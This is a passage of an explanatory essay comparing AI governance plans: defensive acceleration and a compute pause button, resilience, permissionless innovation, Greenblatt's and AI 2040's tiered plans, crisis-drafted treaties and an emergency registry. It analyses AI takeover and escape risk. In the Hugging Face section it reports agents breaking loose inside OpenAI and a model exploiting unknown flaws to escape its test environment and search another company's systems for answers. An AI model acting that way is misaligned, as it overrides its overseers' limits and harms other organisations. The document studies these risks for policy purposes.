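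His plan still assumes a good deal of cooperation, and it fails if too few people take part. In a pandemic he imagines for 2042, filters clean the indoor air, and 60% of people voluntarily wear masks when a pocket tester detects the virus and stay at home if they catch it. If those people neither catch nor spread the disease, the number of others each infected person infects falls by 60%. The outbreak then shrinks if the filters alone have already brought that number below 2.5. If only 30% of people take part, the filters must bring it below about 1.4.

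Buterin also ran polls asking whether people would rather see a very dangerous technology monopolised or delayed by ten years. Respondents overwhelmingly chose delay on three platforms and for three possible monopolists. Online polls are poor evidence of public opinion, but these suggest that people who fear concentrated power may accept a slowdown.

### Resilience instead of non-proliferation

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend similar policies but make a much less alarming forecast. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They reject non-proliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run).

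Like Barnett, they expect that controls would have to get harsher as training got cheaper. Controls would also leave society relying on a few models, and an attacker who found a flaw in one could exploit it everywhere, as worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If a model's weights leaked, the main defence would be gone, and people would have neglected the others.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. Most of their measures, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would help whatever AI turns out to be. A few, including open models and competition between regulators, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They admit this, and would pursue those measures cautiously and be ready to change course.

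That readiness has a limit. A government that changed course could stop the next release, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

Their tone has since become more urgent. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan summed up the world's preparation for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track." By 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, he and Kapoor were warning that schools, hospitals and power grids would be at real risk. They wrote that policymakers who don't invest in resilience will end up forced into more onerous and less effective measures.

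They call a measure extraordinary if it acts on harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features it has, the stronger the case for it must be. But they regard export controls on chips as modest, and they think testing before release could give defenders time to prepare.

Adam Thierer, a libertarian policy analyst, bases his case on liberty rather than a forecast. In his book *Permissionless Innovation*, he argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to restrict one should first have to show it would do serious harm. Courts and existing laws would deal with most problems as they arose. In 2024 he proposed a "learning period" in which Congress would hold back new AI rules, including state rules. Even this plan needs a central authority, since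 Congress would have to overrule the states. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

The table puts the four questions to all three plans.

| | Defensive acceleration | Resilience | Permissionless innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must agree? | Builders and funders, and the major powers if they need a pause | Legislatures, agencies and the operators of vulnerable systems | Congress and the courts |
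| How do others check? | Open designs that anyone can test | Incident reports and simulated attacks | Evidence of harm |
| What happens to those who don't take part? | They may be liable for damage | They stay exposed and may endanger others | They pay damages after causing harm |
| What powers does the plan create? | Few, apart from the power to pause | Spending and reporting powers, spread over many bodies | A federal power to override states |

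### When AI finds a flaw in software

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) reports that by March 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model could hack as well as a nation state. In April the company announced Project Glasswing, an attempt to prevent a cybersecurity crisis. Attackers and defenders can both use this skill, so a lot depends on what happens after a model finds a flaw.

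Someone who finds a software flaw usually tells the maintainers privately. The maintainers write and release a fix, which everyone who runs the software then has to install. If the maintainers don't act in reasonable time, the finder may warn the public, which also tips off attackers. Random Developer (2025), in *Random Developer's Shortform*, points out that this custom depends on somebody being able to fix the flaw. Many weaknesses in the physical world have no fix, and publicising those mostly helps attackers.

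Defenders therefore have to share what they know with one another while keeping it from attackers. Suppose the maintainers take *F* days to write a fix and an operator takes another *U* days to install it. Attackers either find the flaw themselves on day *G* or work it out from the published fix, which takes them *R* days. The operator is exposed for

*F* + *U* − min(*G*, *F* + *R*) days,

or not at all if the result is negative. The next table assumes that the fix takes 30 days to write and that attackers need one day to learn from it.

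| Operator | Attackers find the flaw four months later | Attackers find it on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| Technology company that installs in 2 days | Exposed for 1 day | Exposed for 32 days |
| Hospital that installs in 90 days | Exposed for 89 days | Exposed for 120 days |

With these invented figures, a four-month lead almost eliminates the technology company's exposure but reduces the hospital's by only about a quarter. A one-year lead would not reduce either's exposure further, because attackers would still learn from the fix. If the hospital halved its installation time, its exposure would fall from 89 days to 44.

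This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view that spending on weak operators matters more than keeping models scarce. But scarcity still has some value, because if attackers without a good model needed two weeks to turn the fix into an attack, the hospital's exposure would fall to 76 days.

Installing fixes faster is also risky. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) lists rushed patching among the explanations for a rise in outages in November. According to the Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), the US director of national intelligence attributed an outage at the National Security Agency to rushed patching. Hospitals, for example, have good reason to test a fix before installing it on machines that keep patients alive.

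It is harder to settle who should pay for these defences. Big technology companies can protect themselves, but volunteers write much of the software they depend on. Buterin observes that funding schemes based on popularity overlook this background work. His alternative, "deep funding", asks jurors which of two projects contributed more to a third, then uses competing AI models to extend their answers to all the other comparisons. For schools, hospitals and power grids, Kapoor and Narayanan want simulated attacks using AI, and rewards for people who report flaws. Governments would have to pay for much of this, though Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US federal government isn't known for doing such work well.

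If attackers find the flaw first, there may be no fix for weeks. Operators then have to notice the break-in, disconnect the affected machines, restore them from backups and warn others. A victim that hides an attack to protect its reputation leaves others without that warning, so voluntary reporting may not be enough.

Rivals can cooperate on defence when the danger is plain. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported in early December that three US government bodies had issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle issued their own, and both groups urged a rapid move to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Nobody can complete that move alone, because both ends of a connection must support the new method. But it is much easier to agree on than a limit on the speed of AI development,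 because no company has to give up a lead.

Mowshowitz adds that such discoveries could have terrifying consequences if American companies' closed models did not have a large lead. Defenders had time to prepare partly because few others had models as capable. This is a problem for anyone who wants to spread both defences and models as widely as possible.

### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each sequence with those of known pathogens and refuse suspicious customers. Kapoor and Narayanan favour better screening because an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, whether or not an AI supplied it.

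Screening DNA orders takes closer coordination than patching software. A hospital that patches its software protects itself even if no other hospital does. A DNA company that screens orders pays for the checks and may lose the customer, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Even if nine in ten suppliers screen perfectly, an attacker can still order from the tenth.

An attacker could also split a dangerous DNA sequence between several companies, which might notice only if they compared orders. Buterin promotes cryptographic tools that let people compute with data without revealing it, and these might protect customers' research during such a comparison. Somebody would still have to make every supplier take part. Screening is non-proliferation applied to DNA instead of AI, and it would need laws in every country with a supplier.

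### Liability and a pause button

Critics of Buterin's 2023 essay argued that superintelligence might arrive within about six years, too soon for the world to rebuild its defences, and he found this their most compelling criticism. He had not proposed any specific way to slow dangerous AI, so he added two proposals in 2025.

Buterin's milder proposal is liability. He would hold users responsible first, because they decide what to do with a model, and then the companies that develop it or offer it as a service, because they can afford to pay. He would also consider making owners liable for equipment that an AI takes over while causing a catastrophe. This would give every data centre and laboratory owner a reason to secure their equipment, but it could ruin a hospital that had done its best. No defendant could pay for a large enough disaster. Buterin also notes that lawsuits can't restrain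 militaries, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

If liability wasn't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for one or two years. A 90% cut would reduce a year of computing to about five weeks' worth at the normal rate, and a 99% cut would reduce it to less than four days' worth.

One way to do this is to put a small trusted chip in every piece of industrial AI hardware. The hardware would run only if it received three signatures each week from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. Buterin limits the power this creates in several ways:

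- it leaves out consumer devices, and the nuisance of going online every week would discourage anyone from extending it to them;
- a 90% to 99% target makes it unnecessary to force small countries to join;
- the same signatures unlock every device, so the bodies could not quietly exempt an army or a favoured company.

Requiring all three signatures would let any one body shut down most of the world's AI, or threaten to do so to win an unrelated favour. A shutdown could also happen by accident. If each body independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing to sign in any given week, the chance of an unintended shutdown within a year would be about 14%. Requiring only two signatures would reduce that to less than one in 6,000, but two bodies could then overrule a third that saw danger.

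The button would also need almost as much agreement as a compute treaty. Chipmakers in every major producing country, including China, would have to install the lock. The millions of AI chips already in use don't have one, so the button might not reach 90% of the world's compute until most of those chips had worn out. Coinlive reported a reader's complaint that the idea was naive without military enforcement. Buterin agreed that the task was daunting, but replied that almost every proposal for dealing with powerful AI is difficult.

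Buterin is much less willing to let one side hold such power. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) defends "Plan C", a surgical pause that the companies most serious about alignment would take together if a global pause fails. Buterin (2026) replies in *Contra Scott on SURA* that this is in practice the same as a nationalist race, because in both cases people who think they are the good guys speed up to stay ahead of the bad guys. That is a little unfair, since Alexander still prefers a global pause, but every company in a race can tell itself that it is one of the good guys and has to stay ahead.

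Buterin prefers wider defences and more access to open-weight models, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026). He also suggests splitting up model weights, presumably so that no holder could run a model alone. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports that he also supports international oversight, so he still sees a need for some central institutions.

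### If one system escapes

Dispersed defence works best against harm that people can survive and learn from. Buterin's historical examples include smog and damage to the ozone layer, which people had time to notice and reverse. An uncontrolled superintelligence might not leave time for a second attempt.

Suppose each organisation with a dangerous model has a 1% chance per year of losing control of it, independently of the others. The table shows the chance that at least one system escapes and does irreversible harm.

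| Organisations | No defences | Defences stop 90% of escapes | Defences stop 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |

A world with a hundred such organisations needs defences that stop 99% of escapes to be as safe as a world with one organisation and no defences. Good filters and quick patching might stop that many attacks by ordinary criminals, but nobody knows whether they could stop as many by a system that is better at hacking than all the defenders.

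Narayanan and Kapoor question the premise because they expect an AI system to have to prove itself in less important work before anyone lets it make consequential decisions, so a badly behaved one would fail early. The attack on Hugging Face counts against this, because nobody had decided to trust the agents involved with access to other companies' computers. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, agents had begun breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, about two months before the attack.

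But the same incident began inside one of the most closely guarded companies in the world, and OpenAI did not disclose it until the end of July. If only a few companies or states hold AI, everyone depends on their competence and honesty. The table also leaves out deliberate abuse. If a monopoly on such AI had a 10% chance of producing a permanent tyranny, five rivals with no defences would be safer, provided the two outcomes are equally bad.

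The choice between spreading AI widely and limiting the number of dangerous systems depends mainly on how much harm a single escape could do. If people could contain the harm, the risk of spreading AI widely is worth accepting to avoid a monopoly. The case for limits is much stronger if one escape could destroy humanity, because even excellent defences may not be enough. Buterin takes that possibility seriously, so he wants a way to pause AI as well as defences such as air filters.

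### Chinese models that anyone can download

The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the leading American models by some months. American companies are adopting these Chinese models because they are cheap, capable and easy to customise. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes a report by two Republican committee chairs that names Airbnb and DoorDash among the users. The report warns that removing the models later would take years and recommends barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

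These models weaken any plan that relies on American companies alone. If Washington blocks the release of a dangerous American model and a similar Chinese one appears for download six months later, the block has only delayed access by six months. The delay helps only if defenders use it well, which is Kapoor and Narayanan's argument for resilience. Limits on hardware would remain more effective, because running thousands of copies of a downloaded model still requires a great many chips.

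The same models can both help and endanger dispersed defence. A hospital or a volunteer programmer can use one to look for flaws without anyone's permission, and no government can cut off their access overnight, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June. But attackers can use the models too, and can remove safeguards that a company would enforce on its own servers.

The supply of these models is not very dispersed either, because it depends on a small number of Chinese companies continuing to publish their best work and on Beijing continuing to let them. The export controls that China proposed in October would exempt technology already public through open-source releases, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). If Beijing later stopped new releases, people could keep the models they had already downloaded, but their defences would gradually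 fall behind those of anyone with newer models.

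## Plans prepared for several levels of cooperation

Most of the plans described so far depend on one guess about how far rivals will cooperate. MIRI's treaty works only if both the United States and China want a halt, while Aschenbrenner, who proposes a race, assumes that China will not agree until the United States has nearly won. If the guess is wrong, the plan offers little help. Some planners prepare a different response for each level of cooperation. Others draft agreements now in case governments suddenly want them.

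### Greenblatt's plans

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks five plans by how much political will they need. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. All five plans address the risk that misaligned AI systems take control from people. The fifth, Plan E, which the title omits, covers a world that makes almost no effort.

| Plan | Who acts | Time gained for safety | Safety work that fits |
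|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, cooperating closely | About 10 years | A very large research effort while capabilities grow slowly |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | A shorter, concentrated effort |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | Urgent work on misalignment, then a fast handoff to AI systems |
| D | A small team inside a company with little interest in the problem | Little or none | Getting useful safety research out of AI systems with limited compute |
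| E | Almost nobody | None | Building political will |

A handoff means letting AI systems take over the work, including making their successors safe. Under Plan C, the handoff might be "janky", done in a hurry with whatever methods were available.

Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Despite the lower risk under Plan A, Greenblatt recommended concentrating on Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most.

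In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a much more detailed set of plans, with Greenblatt as one of six authors. *AI 2040* calls its own Plan A, the verified US–China slowdown mentioned earlier, "a recommendation, not a prediction". Plan B now means sabotaging China's AI programme to lengthen the American lead, and a new Plan S would shut down frontier development altogether. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, reports Eli Lifland's estimates for the plans and how likely five of the authors thought each one was to happen.

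| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI capable of a takeover | Chance of avoiding a takeover | Odds of it happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company spends part of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
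| D: race, with at least 1% of resources for safety | About 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

Lifland assumes that someone attempts each plan from early 2029, and is "very much not confident" in the exact figures. Every author who gave odds thought Plan D was the most likely.

These numbers help explain Greenblatt's advice. Suppose campaigners make Plan A one percentage point more likely and Plan D one point less likely. The overall chance of avoiding a takeover rises by 0.47 points, because that chance is 72% under Plan A and 25% under Plan D. The median author thinks Plan D is 30% likely, so safety researchers would achieve the same gain by raising the chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan D from 25% to 26.6%.

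Greenblatt nonetheless supports pursuing diplomacy. In a comment that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Greenblatt called the new Plan A unlikely but worth pushing for, partly because a badly executed version would still help and could lead to a better one.

### Objections to the plans

Risk estimates differ most in the middle of the range. Hamamoto reports that under Plan C, Greenblatt puts the risk of a takeover at about 20%, while Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo put it at about 70%. If Greenblatt is right, a company that uses its lead well has a good chance of success. If Larsen and Kokotajlo are right, preparing for Plan C mostly means preparing for a likely failure, and safety researchers should try to move the world out of Plan C.

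Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that even Plan A would work as written, because he thinks people working with AIs on alignment are likely to converge on wrong answers. But he thinks the attempt might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut development down. The authors have some sympathy with a shutdown, but they prefer Plan A because they expect a shutdown deal to collapse within a decade or so, with less safety research done in the meantime.

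Richard Ngo, who helped to improve the plan, complained that readers can't easily tell which parts are recommendations and which are there for realism. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that the plan seems to assume that by 2028 American leaders will see AI as a race to superintelligence with China, yet will leave the technology in private hands. The reader suggested that a president who saw AI that way might take over the companies.

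Sorting plans by political will can also make the levels look more separate than they are. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that by late July, Kokotajlo thought the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's.

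That would make a lead last much longer. By the earlier formula, a country with a six-month lead that slows to half speed stays ahead for 12 months if its rival continues at full speed. If the slowdown also cut the rival to three-quarters speed, the lead would last 24 months, and the delay gained would double from 6 months to 12. Domestic rules could then be worth having even if China never accepted the invitation.

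In August the AI Futures Project proposed four domestic rules that Congress could consider. The first would temporarily pause improvements to frontier capabilities. The second would make companies reserve minimum shares of their compute for customers and for safety research. The third would cap the capability of the models that companies use to automate AI research, and the fourth would set a maximum level of risk for outside assessors to enforce.

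Plan A also prepares for its own collapse. Chips would pile up during the slowdown, so a race that resumed later would go faster than the original. The plan therefore proposes that the United States build its new data centres in Mongolia and China build its own in Canada, where each side could lose them without an attack on anyone's homeland. One critic couldn't imagine Canadian voters agreeing to host thousands of Chinese data centres.

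*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* recommends that planners cover as many scenarios and rely on as few conditions as possible. It cites a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher that compares four scenarios and favours an "off switch". Under this plan, the world would first build the means to stop dangerous AI work and decide later whether to use them. This lets people who disagree about a halt work together. But even a plan with few conditions can have ones that are hard to meet, and building the switch would require much of the control over chips that a treaty needs.

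### Rules written after a disaster

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that binding international rules may become possible only after a crisis. They wrote in March, before the companies' pledges, and thought coordination at the frontier was close to impossible.

Their reasons go beyond distrust. The US government can regulate American companies without anyone's help and currently prefers not to. The Chinese government can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models. Other countries care more about getting access to AI than about restraining it, and international bodies can't compel anyone to comply. Companies also far outspend regulators. Britain promised its AI safety institute £100 million over two years, which Wilkinson and colleagues say is less than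 the major companies spend in a week.

A crisis can briefly loosen these constraints by making the harm of doing nothing obvious and letting officials bypass the usual vetoes. The results range from lasting rules to very little. The table compares three crises that Wilkinson and colleagues studied with the attack on Hugging Face.

| Crisis | Who was hurt? | Did people agree on the cause? | Were institutions ready? | What followed |
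|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crash, 2007–08 | All the major economies | Largely | Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 | New capital rules for banks and a Financial Stability Board |
| WannaCry ransomware, 2017 | More than 200,000 computers in 100 countries | Yes, a known software flaw | In Britain, but not internationally | British reforms, and little international change |
| Covid-19 | Every country | No, its origins became a political dispute | A weakened World Health Organization | Improvised national policies, and later an agreement with few binding duties |
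| Hugging Face attack, 2026 | Mainly one company | Largely, AI agents at OpenAI | Company safety teams and a few government institutes | Pledges and a voluntary accord |

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce good rules when it harms all the major powers, its cause is clear, experts already have recognised authority, and institutions already exist. Only the crash met all these conditions. One success doesn't prove that every condition is necessary, but Covid is strong evidence that shared harm isn't enough.

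Covid may also be the closer parallel for AI. A dangerous system would probably escape from a particular company in the United States or China, so the other government would have someone to blame. The two governments still lack agreed definitions of an incident, which would be most valuable in that situation.

Governments would draft agreements now and sign them later. The drafts would fix the core duties, the definitions and the broad approach to enforcement. The rest would come in modules, so that a treaty responding to a banking crisis could differ from one responding to an AI-designed pathogen. Existing bodies would handle as much of the enforcement as possible.

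Pre-agreed red lines would define unacceptable risks, and crossing a line would trigger a set response. For example, evidence that someone was using AI to design a biological weapon could create a duty to report it. Wilkinson and colleagues also want companies to build shutdown mechanisms and agree in advance on who does what in an emergency. Competition law could be an obstacle if those arrangements included a promise to slow down together.

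Their model for a ready-made agreement is a draft amendment to the Montreal Protocol to gradually cut the use of HFCs, a group of refrigerant gases. American officials had the text ready years before governments adopted it in 2016 as the Kigali Amendment. No disaster prompted the governments to act. The example therefore supports drafting early more than waiting for a crisis, since opinion can shift for other reasons.

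Wilkinson and colleagues want domestic emergency powers to start automatically when defined conditions are met, subject to court oversight and strict transparency. This partly answers the fear that frightened people will accept permanent surveillance, because officials would have agreed on the limits before anyone panicked, but a government could still ignore those limits. Those absent from the drafting could also have rules imposed on them, as many poorer countries did after the crash.

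### Did the 2026 incidents work this way?

The attack on Hugging Face had some features of a turning point. About 1,200 agents took part, according to Hamamoto. 80,000 Hours describes a model that used previously unknown software flaws to break out of its test environment and searched another company's systems for the answers. Amodei cited the incident in his September essay, and the rival chief executives who endorsed him had just seen what their own products might do.

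But the faster pace of AI progress would have worried him even without the attack. Nor did the attack start the diplomacy between governments, because Trump and Xi had agreed to hold AI talks in May, before it happened. The attack therefore probably explains some of the companies' change of mind and less of the diplomacy.

Governments have accepted no binding limit, roughly as one would expect from the Chatham House conditions after an attack that hurt mainly one company. The US–China incident channel is evidence against the more pessimistic claim that coordination is nearly impossible without a crisis, but it doesn't commit either side to slowing down.

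People who fear an AI takeover have a more basic objection to relying on crises, which is that the event that finally convinces everyone might also remove their ability to respond. Wilkinson and colleagues call their own approach second-best.

### Is there a deal to find?

Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that supporters of international rules have mistaken a conflict of interests for a coordination problem. They usually assume that a good enough design would suit all the major powers. The United States wants little from other countries on AI regulation, and its suspicion of China would sink any Chinese proposal. Smaller powers lack the leverage and expertise to push a plan through.

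With the payoffs used earlier, both sides in the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma prefer pacing together to racing together. Suppose instead that one government values pacing together at 1.5, racing together at 2 and racing alone at 3. Better verification can't resolve this situation, which game theorists call a deadlock, because the government will race even if inspections are perfect and its rival is sure to pace.

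If an accident lowered the value of racing together from 2 to 1, the government would start to prefer a joint slowdown to a joint race. It would still do best by racing alone, so the deadlock would become a prisoner's dilemma, where inspections and penalties become useful. If the accident also made racing alone worth less than 1.5, the game would be a stag hunt, and reassurance might be enough. A draft treaty that was useless before the accident could therefore be badly needed soon after it.

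Leicht's example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The naval arms race after the First World War continued for years despite its cost, and ended when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships.

He also thinks that early agreements go out of date because governments keep changing their minds about what AI is. The EU's AI Act began as technical consumer regulation. Once heads of government took notice, they reopened the earlier compromises and the law almost failed. A treaty begun with deepfakes in mind would fare badly if leaders later saw AI as a military technology.

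So Leicht expects narrow deals that leaders make in a hurry, in response to things that have already happened:

- a cyberattack or an engineered disease that threatens several states;
- the spread of dangerous AI to a rogue government;
- an arms race that has become too expensive;
- economic disruption that leads to mass migration.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is his best precedent. It dealt with one danger from one country, and China and Russia joined, but it didn't last. He cites the Treaty of Versailles as a warning, because angry politicians sidelined the experts and made a settlement that helped to wreck Germany.

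In practice, Leicht and Chatham House want much the same thing, which is short, modular drafts written in the language of the officials who will have to use them. A minister at a crisis meeting should be able to take one clause and leave the rest. MIRI's fifteen articles are harder to separate because the limit on training depends on the rules about chips and research, although chip tracking could stand alone. Leicht would also put more effort into informing governments such as Switzerland, Qatar and India, which may have to host the talks or broker the deal.

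Events in 2026 fit much of Leicht's argument. Trump and Xi themselves made narrow bilateral deals, and neither wanted a slowdown. But the argument is stronger against limits than against warning channels, which can benefit each side whatever the other intends. Governments therefore didn't have to wait for a disaster before creating one.

### Starting with a few

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes preparations that don't depend on the US and Chinese governments. Companies' if-then commitments focus on preventing a disaster. They contain very little about how developers, cloud providers and governments would respond together if prevention failed, so the people in charge might have their most important conversations for the first time during a crisis.

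Mengesha proposes a registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as one in which a model copies itself out of a company but can't improve itself further. Each participant would file a plan in advance stating what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would compare the plans, look for gaps and run regular exercises. Participants might post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

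A central registry would save companies a lot of negotiation. Twelve companies would need 66 exchanges to explain their plans to one another in pairs, but only 12 filings with a registry. Some filings would have to stay confidential, because a detailed account of how a company responds to an attack would also help an attacker.

Mengesha considers a global scheme unrealistic for now and would begin with one country, a pair such as the United States and Britain, or a group of companies. The early schemes could have different rules as long as their procedures were compatible enough to join up later. This approach resembles the climate models in which a coalition starts small and grows.

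The stag hunt suggests that forming groups helps only if members make one another more reliable. Nine independent rivals who are each 90% reliable will all pace only 39% of the time, as calculated earlier. If they formed three groups that each held together 90% of the time, all nine would pace 73% of the time, which is above the two-thirds the developer needs. But if the three members of a group acted independently, each would have to be about 97% reliable for the group to hold together 90% of the time.

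Mengesha admits that companies might file impressive plans they don't intend to follow, and that the process could create false confidence. The proposed registry also covers emergency responses more than everyday restraint, so it wouldn't slow a race by itself. But it can start with a handful of willing participants, and even a few honest filings would give the others information they don't have today.

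### Does a fallback weaken the first choice?

A government that prepares for weak cooperation may make strong cooperation less likely. If A is 70% sure that B will pace, A should pace too. If A then learns that B has a well-funded plan for winning a race, and A's confidence falls to 65%, A should race, even if B meant the plan only as insurance.

Planning only for strong cooperation is also risky, because anyone who did so would have to improvise if Plan A didn't happen. Even the higher range that 80,000 Hours gives for Plan A or something like it is 5–20%, which leaves at least an 80% chance that it won't happen.

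Lifland's figures allow a rough comparison. Let *P* be the chance of achieving Plan A, and suppose that Plan D happens otherwise. The chance of avoiding a takeover is then

72*P* + 25(1 − *P*) = 25 + 47*P* per cent.

Now suppose that preparing a fallback turns Plan D into Plan C, which succeeds 40% of the time, but frightens rivals so much that Plan A becomes impossible. Preparing the fallback is still better whenever *P* is below about 32%, as it is in every estimate the authors gave. If the fallback only raises Plan D's success rate from 25% to 30%, it is worth losing Plan A only when *P* is below about 11%, and several of the authors' estimates could be above or below that.

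Few preparations would damage Plan A as much as preparing to sabotage China's data centres, which gives Beijing a reason to race and to hide what it is doing. Research on alignment, protection against theft, better tests and incident reporting are useful under every plan, and a rival has little reason to fear them. Chip tracking at home is also useful, and a treaty would need it later. AI 2040 warns that Washington might adopt the sabotage in Plan B without the slowdown that was supposed to justify it.

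Forecasts can do some of the same damage. The published odds for Plan A are honest, but a politician who reads "3–15%" may decide not to pursue it. When critics say that America or China would never agree, Mowshowitz replies, "Not with that attitude." His reply is fair in a stag hunt, where low expectations can keep both sides racing, but optimism does not resolve a deadlock.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) defends writing down the ambitious version of a plan. Scott Alexander asks what it would take to tell our children honestly that we rose to the occasion, and thinks it is a problem if people can't even imagine an answer. He also hopes the plan will serve as a minimum standard for judging politicians' proposals. Voters could apply that standard in 2028 even if no candidate adopted the plan.
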